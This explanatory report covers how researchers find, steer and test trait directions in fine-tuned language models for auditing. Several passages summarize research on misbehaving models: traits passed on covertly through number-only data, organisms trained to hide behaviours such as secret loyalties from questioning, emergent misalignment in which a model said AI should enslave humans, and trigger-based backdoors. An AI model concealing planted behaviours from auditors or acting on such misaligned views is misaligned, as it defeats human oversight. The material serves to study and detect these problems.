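# Finding and Testing Trait Directions in Fine-Tuned Language Models

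## What is a trait direction?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers adapt one to a purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can give the model a trait, such as a habit of flattery or a harmful persona, whether or not the developers intended it. A trait direction is a vector (a list of numbers), and researchers claim that the model's internal numbers shift along it as the trait gets stronger or weaker. A good trait direction would let them detect the trait and perhaps weaken it.

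In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from training data that never expresses the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to produce it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. The experimenters give one copy of the model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction at the head of every conversation) to love cats and think about them all the time. They ask it to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550, and discard every reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They never give the student the instruction about cats, but when someone asks for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

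Now suppose an auditor has the student's weights but not the data. The data would not help her much, because a person reading it would see only numbers. She can chat with the model, but she has no reason to ask about animals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes this cat model among 33 test cases in which the investigator starts without the data or the purpose of the fine-tuning. The auditor can still examine the model's internals, and she usually has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

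### Weights, activations and layers

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, roughly seven billion of them here, arranged in matrices. They stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with the input.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP, which works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector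 into a score for each possible next token. Below, "activation" usually means the residual stream's vector at one layer and one token.

We look for directions instead of inspecting the vector's entries one at a time because there is no reason to expect a single entry, such as number 17, to mean anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues point out that the layers read from and write to the residual stream only through matrices, so someone could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A direction can mix all the entries at once, and it keeps its meaning after the rotation because it rotates with the space.

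The base model is the model before the fine-tuning being studied. The cat student's base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although earlier fine-tuning had already made it a chat assistant. For each weight matrix, the weight change ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base model's matrix.

### LoRA

Most of the fine-tuned models in this field come from one economical method, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns only an addition to it, which has to be the product of two thin matrices:

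W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Whoever trains the model chooses the rank, r. In practice, a constant factor also scales the product. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 1,000,000 numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 8 × 1,000 in B and 8 × 1,000 in A, for a total of 16,000, or 1.6 per cent as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

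The case of rank 1 shows what this has to do with directions. B is then a single column b and A a single row a, and for an input x the change in the matrix's output is

ΔW x = b (a · x)

The row a determines how strongly each input triggers the change, and the column b determines the line along which the output moves, which is the same for every input. At rank 8 there are eight such terms, so the change in the output always lies in a space of at most eight dimensions. This makes an adapter convenient to search, but it also means that a finding such as "the fine-tuning acts along a few directions" is partly an effect of the method, because the trainer chose the low rank before training.

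### Projection, cosine and chance

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let an activation be h = (2, 1, 2) and a trait direction d = (3, 0, 4). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so h has length 3 and d has length 5. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector, u = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

The projection of h onto d measures how far h reaches along that direction. Multiply the entries of h and u pairwise and add:

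h · u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8

The cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of h, which gives 2.8 / 3 ≈ 0.93. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. Doubling h would double the projection but leave the cosine unchanged. The projection is therefore useful for measuring how much of a trait an activation carries, and the cosine for checking whether two vectors point the same way.

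This research often uses two operations on activations, steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction. For example, h + 5u = (5, 1, 6), whose projection is 7.8. Ablation subtracts the part of h that lies along the direction, which gives h − 2.8u = (0.32, 1, −0.24), whose projection is zero. Both operations leave the second entry at 1 because the second entry of d is 0.

Whether a cosine is high depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, 0.93 is not especially high, because the cosine between two random vectors exceeds it in size about one time in fifteen. In n dimensions, we can rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a random unit vector is then the random vector's first entry. The squares of the random vector's n entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/n. The cosine averages zero by symmetry,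 and its typical size is 1/√n. This is 0.58 for n = 3 and 0.009 for the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3, where even a cosine of 0.1 would be eleven times the typical size.

The 1/√n rule holds for random vectors, but activations are not random. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) compared the shift that fine-tuning produces in a student's activations with the shift that the trait-inducing system prompt produces in the teacher's. The control was a student fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. Its cosines stayed at about 0.1, whereas random vectors of a few thousand dimensions would give about 0.02. A control model is therefore a safer baseline than 1/√n.

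### Correlation, control and use

"This is the cat direction" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

The weakest link between a direction and a trait is correlation, which means that activations reach further along the direction when the trait is present. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) started with a model that handles both text and pictures. They trained students on number sequences from teachers told to love a particular animal, colour, pattern or other thing. For each trait, they built a direction from the base model's activations on pictures of that trait and of other things in its category. They then showed the students unrelated pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the activations had moved along the direction towards the student's own trait. The shift was about as large for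 colours as for animals.

They also used the students as the text encoder in an image generator, the part that processes the prompt. With animal students, the generator drew the student's animal 4 to 9 percentage points more often than with the original model, depending on the prompt. With colour students, the change was under one point, even though the activations had shifted towards purple.

Control is the claim that moving activations along the direction changes the trait, and testing it requires an intervention. Amjith and colleagues added the average shift that fine-tuning had produced in a colour student to the noun in the prompt, at eight times its original size, but the colour still did not appear. The shift's small size may partly explain this failure, since before scaling it covers only about 3 per cent of the distance that naming the trait in the prompt would. Adding a cat student's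 average shift to every token did change which animal the generator drew. In the text-only case, Blank and colleagues added the student's average shift to the base model while it ran, without any fine-tuning, and the model expressed the trait much more often.

That result leaves open whether the fine-tuned student uses this direction to produce its cat answers. Almost any vector that represents cats might make a model talk about cats, including one from a model that was never fine-tuned. Use is the claim that the model relies on the direction to produce the trait, and testing it requires removing the direction from a model that already has the trait. Blank and colleagues replaced the student's component along the direction with the base model's component and left everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They preferred this to plain ablation because a projection of zero may be a value the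 model never normally produces. The swap removed over half of the trait behaviour, which is good evidence of use but leaves a good part of the behaviour unexplained.

Removal tests can also mislead. If the trait survives, the model may hold the same information along a second direction. If the trait disappears, the direction may have carried something more general that the trait depends on, such as the ability to name animals at all, so the experimenter has to check that unrelated answers stay the same.

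### Activations or weight changes

An auditor can look for a trait direction in the activations or in the weight change. Activations exist only once the model has an input, and what she finds can depend on the input she chooses. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned student models to prefer wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. At one LoRA rank, 50.4 per cent of answers contained the word "wolf" with that prompt and 12.9 per cent did with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before fine-tuning. An auditor who left the prompt out could easily conclude that the model had not acquired the preference.

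The weight change, ΔW, does not depend on the prompt, so this mistake cannot happen with it. But ΔW is a set of matrices, and researchers have to choose how to get a direction from them. ΔW alone also does not show which inputs bring out the trait.

The practical requirements differ too:

| What the auditor examines | Inputs to run | Base model | Labelled examples | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
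| Activations of the fine-tuned model alone | Yes | No | Yes, with and without the trait | No |
| Differences between the activations of the two models | Yes, though unrelated text can serve | Yes, run on the same inputs | No | No |
| Weight change | No | Its weights, unless the LoRA adapter comes as a separate file | No | No |

Using labelled examples requires the auditor to suspect the trait already, since they must sort the examples into "cat-loving" and "not cat-loving". The methods in the other two rows avoid this, but both need the base model, which an outsider may not have if the developer never released it. LoRA does not always solve this problem. Hu and colleagues designed the adapter so that a developer can add BA into W₀ and release one ordinary matrix, and nobody can recover the adapter from that matrix alone.

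None of the methods in the table requires the training data. Each produces a direction, which is a list of numbers, so finding a word for it, such as "cat", takes a further step. For example, Amjith and colleagues compare the weight change with directions for 12,688 English words, which they compute by running the base model on short phrases.

### Models with a known trait

To check whether such methods work, researchers test them on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. The models were also trained not to disclose these behaviours when questioned. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool given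 to the investigator raised that to 58.0 per cent. It generated many varied openings of text for the model to continue, and did not use the model's internals. Access to activations helped on some models and not on others.

Model organisms may also differ from the models auditors will actually face. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on a single narrow subject leaves traces clear enough to show up even on unrelated web text, and that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removes them. Such traces would make the methods look better than they are. A damaged organism, on the other hand, can make a sound method look weak. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that, across 19 organisms, a simple readout of a model's activations recovered the planted behaviour better when the model had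 kept more of its general knowledge and chat ability.

Two kinds of organism come up repeatedly. One shows emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Similar misbehaviour did not follow when the user in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class.

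The other kind is the subliminal student, like the one that prefers cats. Such students are harder to produce than their fame suggests. The student must share the teacher's base model, and the LoRA rank also matters. Nief and colleagues got the strongest cat preference at rank 8 and the strongest eagle preference at rank 64, and they never transmitted a preference for dolphins. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw it only under low-rank training. Cloud's team produced it in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not publish how that service trains, so outsiders cannot check whether those results depend on low-rank training.

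## How is a trait direction found in activations?

An auditor who already suspects a trait, such as flattery, can look for its direction in the model's activations without a copy of the base model. The auditor usually has the model answer the same questions with and without the trait, then takes the difference between the two average activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this in 2025, building what they called persona vectors for flattery, hallucination (making things up) and "evil". The procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

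### From a description to a vector

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used the procedure to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They first described altruistic answers as ones that stress helping others without expecting anything back, often to the speaker's disadvantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as giving to charity and helping coworkers. Sun and Zhang wrote 500 prompts by putting each of ten instructions, five for altruism and five for the opposite, before every dilemma. Such instructions can be very short. For a planning trait, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) pairs "Respond like a strategic planner." with "Do not plan or outline."

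Models do not always follow these instructions, so the answers need filtering. Sun and Zhang had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, score each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. They kept a pair only if the answer to the altruistic instruction scored at least 50 and the other answer scored below 50.

They then ran Qwen over each finished answer, recorded the activations at every layer, and averaged them over the answer's tokens. This gives one vector per answer and layer. The persona vector at a layer is the mean difference:

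v = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

Here n is the number of pairs kept, pᵢ is the average activation of the altruistic answer in pair i, and qᵢ is that of its counterpart.

Suppose two pairs pass the filter, and each activation has three entries. The first altruistic answer has two tokens, with activations (5, 1, 4) and (3, 1, 6), which average to (4, 1, 5). The selfish answer in that pair averages (2, 1, 1). In the second pair, the altruistic answer averages (5, 6, 3) and the selfish answer averages (1, 6, −1). Subtracting the selfish average from the altruistic one gives (2, 0, 4) for the first pair and (4, 0, 4) for the second, so the mean difference is v = (3, 0, 4). The second entry might reflect the subject of the question. It changes from 1 to 6 between the two questions but cancels within each pair, which is why both answers in a pair should respond to the same question.

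To monitor the trait, we project new activations onto v, whose unit vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8), as in the earlier projection example. The two altruistic answers project to 6.4 and 5.4, averaging 5.9, and the selfish ones average 0.9. The activation from that example, (2, 1, 2), projects to 2.8, somewhat closer to the selfish average.

Steering adds βv to the activation while the model generates text, where β sets the strength. With β = 0.5, the activation (2, 1, 2) becomes (3.5, 1, 4) and projects to 5.3, which is typical of an altruistic answer. A β of 1 moves the activation by the whole gap between the two groups, and a β of 3 moves it by three times that gap, well beyond anything the instructions produced.

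Sun and Zhang tested the real vector in six economic games, using layer 20 of the model's 28. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give away. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of β = 3. At more extreme strengths, the model's stated reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

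Steering away from altruism worked less well. The model became slightly more selfish down to β = −2, but at more negative values its offers in two of the games rose again. The model may not represent selfishness as the opposite of altruism. Consistent with this, activations without any instruction projected about as low as activations with a selfish instruction, but this could equally mean that the model is self-interested by default. Some later work avoids the problem by building a separate vector for each end of a trait.

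They tested their forgiveness vector in a game where the other player had already betrayed the model's trust. With stronger steering, GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving, but the model sent the other player less money. It talked about rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps. A high trait score can therefore mean that the model sounds forgiving without acting that way. Most of the scores below also come from language model judges.

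### Where the method came from, and what it leaves open

The subtraction is older than persona vectors. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces it to activation addition, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023. That method took the difference between the activations of two prompts. In 2024, Nina Rimsky and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs and called this contrastive activation addition. Both methods changed a model's output without changing its weights. Later work, which *VSPO* (2026) summarises, found the effects highly sensitive to how researchers build the vector, which layer they choose and how strongly they steer.

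Researchers choose the layer in several ways. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes fixing it at about half the model's depth for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tried several layers and found that layer 20 was most often the best in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Results from *Steering at the Source* (2026) may explain why certain layers work best. It steered the output of each attention layer and each MLP separately, before that output joined the residual stream. For most traits, only one attention layer had a substantial effect, layer 20 in a Qwen model and layer 14 in a Llama model. The persona direction changed its structure at a specific layer and then stayed stable through the last layer.

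Researchers can also average activations over the prompt instead of the answer, or use only the prompt's last token, and the resulting vectors can behave differently.

The kind of text can matter just as much. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares vectors extracted from descriptions, dialogue and narration. In Apertus-8B, vectors for the same trait from different kinds of text had cosine similarities below 0.5. The dialogue vectors had an average steering effect of 18.6 on dialogue prompts but only 5.3 on narration prompts, though these averages are rough because the effects varied so much between prompts. The procedure doesn't guarantee that a trait has only one direction, so "an altruism direction" is safer wording than "the altruism direction".

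### Which traits respond to steering?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering a model with telling it in the prompt how to behave. They built mean-difference vectors for 50 behaviours at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4), but much lower on characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

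Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a disposition the model already has but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. This is plausible, but some of their own results do not fit it. When they varied the steering strength, characters and formatting habits reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits peaked lower. They also used only one layer, so some of the failed steering attempts might have worked at a different layer.

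Steering also damaged the answers. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. As the steering strength increased, the trait score rose and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. The methods section lists fine-tuning as a third approach, but the paper gives no results for it.

Zeng and colleagues used steering to find out which traits a model already has. They tested 53 traits from four areas: therapy, primary teaching, work as an autonomous agent, and general personality and style. For each trait, they measured the score without steering and how much steering at the highest strength, β = 2.5, raised it, averaged over several layers. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained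 at least 10. A trait was intractable if it started below 70 and barely changed, or if the model would not produce the examples needed to build a vector.

Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and 1 intractable one, while gpt-oss-20b had 18, 29 and 6. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The largest gains were in exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and hallucination. This is partly because of the score scale, since a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points however well the vector works.

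"Evil" was one of the intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers, which left no activations from such answers to average. Zeng and colleagues instead built the vector in a public fine-tuned version of the model that does write them. When they added this vector to the original model, its evil score reached 61.6 out of 100 at the best layer. An auditor could use the same method when safety training blocks the examples she needs, if a less restricted version of the model exists.

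The study leaves some doubt about how specific the vectors are. Zeng and colleagues did not steer with random vectors of the same length, so they cannot tell how much of each gain came from the trait direction and how much came from simply disturbing the model. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so it scored its own answers.

### Regression, principal components and training

The mean difference is only one way to choose a direction. Four invented activations with two entries each show how it compares with regression and principal components. Suppose that a model writes casual and formal answers, both with and without some trait:

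| | With the trait | Without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Casual answer | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Formal answer | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |

The trait adds 1 to the first entry, and formality adds 2 to both entries.

The mean difference is the average activation of answers with the trait minus the average of answers without it. Here the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the direction is (1, 0), which is exactly what the trait adds. But this direction detects the trait poorly, because a formal answer without the trait has a higher projection (2) than a casual answer with it (1).

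Regression finds the direction that best predicts the trait score. It chooses weights w and a constant b to minimize the total squared error between w · a + b and the score for each activation a. Here the solution is w = (1, −1) with b = 0. Subtracting the second entry removes the effect of formality, and the prediction is perfect for all four answers. Regression can also use graded scores, whereas the mean difference needs two groups.

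The leading principal component is the line along which the activations vary most, and finding it requires no labels. For these four points, its direction is roughly (0.75, 0.66), which mostly reflects formality because formality causes more variation than the trait. Researchers often compute it on the differences between paired activations instead, which removes much of the variation unrelated to the trait.

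A vector can also come from training. *SYNC* (2026) describes a method called BiPO that freezes the model's weights and trains only the steering vector. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train the model, changes the vector until the model's probabilities favour answers with the trait. This optimises the model's output directly, but each trait needs a separate training run.

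### Extracted against trained vectors

Gröger and colleagues compared the two approaches on 18 models and nine behaviours. Their trained method, the shift adapter, learns one vector per layer and adds it at every token, whatever the input. They trained it on 400 instructions for each behaviour.

They set it against three kinds of extracted vector: the mean difference, the leading principal component of the same differences, and a vector from prompts that contain worked examples. They added each kind either at its best single layer or at all layers, which made six variants, and chose the strength on 200 separate instructions. All methods then faced another 800 instructions. For each model and behaviour, Gröger and colleagues counted whichever of the six variants did best on those 800, which favours extraction. The trained vectors still won easily:

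| Behaviour | Trained shift | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answer in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Answer as a pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Answer as a grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Average of these four traits | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average of three rules, such as copying the input | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Average of two arbitrary codes, such as a letter cipher | 0.83 | 0.23 |
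| Average of all nine behaviours | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The overall figures of 0.68 and 0.17 are weak evidence about traits like flattery, because five of the nine behaviours are rules or codes and only the pirate and the critic resemble a persona. The gap is smaller on the four traits, where nearly all of the extracted vectors' 0.20 comes from bullet points.

The trait scoring probably also helps a vector that has learned from example answers, because it measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, compared with the unsteered model's overlap. A good pirate answer in different words would score low. But the gap also appears on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts, where GPT-4o-mini judged the steered answers on a scale from 0 to 2. The trained shift averaged 0.87, and the best extracted vector averaged 0.21. Most of these concepts are subjects, such as programming, rather than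 traits.

The trained vectors were poor detectors, however. Gröger and colleagues also used them to tell AxBench texts that contain a concept from texts that do not, and the vectors scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A lower learning rate (smaller training steps) gave vectors that detected slightly better (0.61) but steered slightly worse. The vector that produces a trait most strongly may therefore not help an auditor recognise it.

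### Good predictors that steer badly

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions for the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. This gave every character a graded score on each trait and a description in its own words. They then put these descriptions in the prompt, asked ten general questions, and used regression to predict the scores from the activations.

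The directions found by regression detected traits well, cleanly separating adjectives that fit a trait from adjectives that oppose it, even though the regression had not used those adjectives. The directions of greatest variance were nearly perpendicular to the regression directions and seemed to carry no information about the traits.

To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Steering with a direction from activations averaged over the prompt shifted the choices steadily across the range from introverted to extraverted. A direction from the prompt's last token did not steer reliably, although the adjective test had used directions from that position. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect. Frising and Balcells saw little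 change in open-ended answers.

The invented activations above suggest one explanation. Regression produced (1, −1) because subtracting the second entry helps cancel the effect of formality, even though the trait doesn't affect that entry. Steering along (1, −1) moves a casual answer without the trait from (0, 0) to (1, −1), where the second entry is lower than in any real answer. Steering along the mean difference moves it to (1, 0), the position of a casual answer with the trait. A direction fitted to predict a trait can include entries that improve the prediction but that the trait doesn't affect, and steering changes those entries too.

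*The Steerable Self* reports results that fit this explanation. In small Llama models, adding the mean difference moved Big Five traits both up and down and raised the judge's scores by about 25 per cent at the best layer. Directions from trait predictors did not reliably shift behaviour, even though they peaked at the same layers.

It does not explain why a character description cancelled the effect of steering. The description stays in the prompt, where it can influence every later token, so a vector has to outweigh it. Frising and Balcells also added their vector only at the last token of the input, whereas Zeng and colleagues added theirs throughout the answer. This difference may explain some of the weakness in open-ended answers. Frising and Balcells suggest another possible reason: a trait like extraversion covers many different habits, and an average over all of them may not correspond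 to anything the model uses.

### Do trait directions combine?

Adding the vectors for two traits does not always produce both traits strongly, so researchers cannot rely on a small set of single-trait vectors to build any mixture, such as flattering and dishonest. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs. In 67 pairs, one trait stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points compared with steering it alone, and in the remaining 40, both traits lost more than 20 points.

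All 40 of these failures involved two steerable traits. Pairs with a natural trait never failed this way, as expected, because the model shows that trait without steering. The vectors may also have failed because their combined push was too large. Zeng and colleagues added both at full strength, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one 1.4 times as long. Even a single vector can ruin a model's answers if it is applied too strongly, so a test at lower strengths might have found fewer failures.

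In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing directions instead of adding them. They used eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as introverted thinking (checking ideas for logical consistency) and extroverted intuition (exploring possibilities). The theory lacks good scientific support, and they treated the tendencies only as things they could score.

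They scored more than 2,100 fictional characters on all eight tendencies. To find the direction for one tendency, they subtracted the average activation of the ten lowest-scoring characters from that of the ten highest-scoring ones. For a pair of tendencies, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and extracted a joint direction in the same way. They then approximated the joint direction as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the two single directions, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. The residual is the difference between the joint direction and this sum. Because the joint direction has length 1, the residual's length is 0 if the single directions explain it completely and about 1 if they explain nothing.

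The residual averaged 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B over twelve pairs. When Zai and colleagues tried to rebuild each joint direction from the directions of two unrelated tendencies, the residual averaged 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38. The right pair therefore explains much more of the joint direction than a wrong pair does, but not all of it. Some of the residual may be noise, since each direction is based on only twenty characters. Gemma's low residual is weaker evidence than the other two models' results, because in half of its pairs the joint direction was close to just one of the two single directions.

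Zai and colleagues showed on Llama that a joint direction can raise and lower two scores together, but they did not check whether the rebuilt version steers equally well. A residual of 0.38 means the rebuilt direction is about 22 degrees from the joint one. Gröger and colleagues rotated their trained vectors and found that, in general, at least 90 per cent of the effect on behaviour survived rotations of up to 34 degrees. When they rotated one trait's vector towards another's, that much survived only up to 13 degrees, and half the effect was gone by 26 degrees. If the same holds for extracted vectors, an error of 22 degrees could be harmless or could remove a good part of the effect, depending on whether it points towards another trait.

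## What do activation differences after fine-tuning reveal?

An auditor with no particular trait in mind has no labelled examples, but can run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues found that the average difference, even on the opening words of random web pages, was often enough to identify what the fine-tuning data was about. They call the method the Activation Difference Lens.

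### One vector per position

Minder and colleagues ran both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the activations at the middle layer. For each position j from 1 to 5, they averaged the difference over all samples:

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Here h′ is the fine-tuned model's activation and h is the base model's. The rest of each sample isn't needed because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

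Suppose a sample about the weather has activations (4, 0, 1) in the base model and (4.2, −0.1, 2) in the fine-tuned one, and a sample about football has (0, 5, 1) and (−0.2, 5.1, 2). The differences are (0.2, −0.1, 1) and (−0.2, 0.1, 1), which average to δ = (0, 0, 1). Subtracting removes most of what the text contributes, and averaging cancels changes peculiar to one text, leaving the shift that fine-tuning produces regardless of the text. A trait that alters the activations only on certain prompts would not show up in this average.

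### Turning the vector into words

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the last layer's output. It rescales the vector as the model would after its last layer and multiplies it by the final matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the rows for "cat", "the" and "seven" are (0, 1, 2), (1, 1, 0.5) and (2, 0, −1). Without the rescaling, the scores for δ are 2, 0.5 and −1. If these were the only tokens, converting the scores to probabilities would give "cat" about 79 per cent.

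This shortcut can fail because only the last layers have to match the final matrix, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains. A middle layer may store "cat" along a quite different direction, which later layers rotate into place. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change at the middle layer alters the last layer on average, and uses that estimate to correct the vector before reading it. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The Jacobian lens improved the Activation Difference Lens when the behaviour was a fixed reply or a recurring topic, but not when it was compliance with harmful requests.

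Patchscope, a technique from 2024, uses the model's later layers to translate δ into tokens. The model receives a prompt with a simple pattern, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", followed by a question mark, so that it tends to repeat whatever comes next. Minder and colleagues replaced the activation at the question mark with λδ, where λ sets the strength, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. If δ represents cats, the model should produce "cat".

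The result depends on λ and on the words in the prompt. The researchers therefore tried 30 values of λ, and a language model picked the value that produced the largest group of tokens with related meanings. They also used three sets of example words and kept only the tokens that ranked high with all three. For the cat student from the start of the report, the ten most probable tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

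GPT-5-mini, given the purpose of each fine-tuning, rated 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant at the best position, depending on the type of test model. The exact percentages are uncertain because two other language models rated fewer tokens as relevant. All three rated many more tokens as relevant for the activation difference than for the average activation of the model before or after fine-tuning.

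In the last step, steering, Minder and colleagues added a multiple of δ to every token's activation while the fine-tuned model answered 20 everyday requests. They chose about the largest multiple that left the answers coherent. The fine-tuned model already contains the shift, so steering exaggerates it. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat student mentioned "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

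### A test on 33 models

The test covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat student.

A GPT-5 agent had to describe each organism's fine-tuning. It received the token lists from the logit lens and Patchscope, along with steered and unsteered answers to the 20 requests. In some runs it could also send prompts to both models. The chat-only agents received only the unsteered answers but could send up to 50 prompts. GPT-5-mini graded each description from 1 (nothing correct) to 5. For a false-fact model, a grade of 2 required only the core topic, such as cake baking, and higher grades required specific facts.

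| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly helped the agent find the general subject, but for most organisms it did not reach a grade of 4. The 1 per cent in the last row is odd, because one organism out of 33 would be 3 per cent. The abstract's claim that the method is over 30 times better at finding specific details appears to depend on that figure, so the raw percentages are safer to rely on.

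The agent's success seems to come mostly from the activation differences rather than from clever questioning. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5 that does not reason before answering, the agent with activation differences still reached a grade of 2 for 97 per cent of organisms, while the best chat-only agent fell to 12 per cent.

The agent succeeded completely on the cat student. It identified the preference without sending any prompts, and the example that Minder and colleagues print has a grade of 5.

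The agent partly failed on a cake-baking model built on Gemma 3 1B, which had learned false baking tips such as using a 450-degree oven. Patchscope produced "culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for art and science, and the steered answers turned into recipes. The agent concluded that the model had been fine-tuned for technical cooking instruction, and this received a score of 3. The published excerpt of the agent's description names the subject and style but none of the false tips, so an auditor relying on it would not know that the model's advice was wrong.

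An auditor may not have the exact model that preceded the fine-tuning, so Minder and colleagues also compared ten of the false-fact models with the original pretrained model, which had no chat training. The activation differences then also included the effects of chat training, but the agent's grades were not significantly lower.

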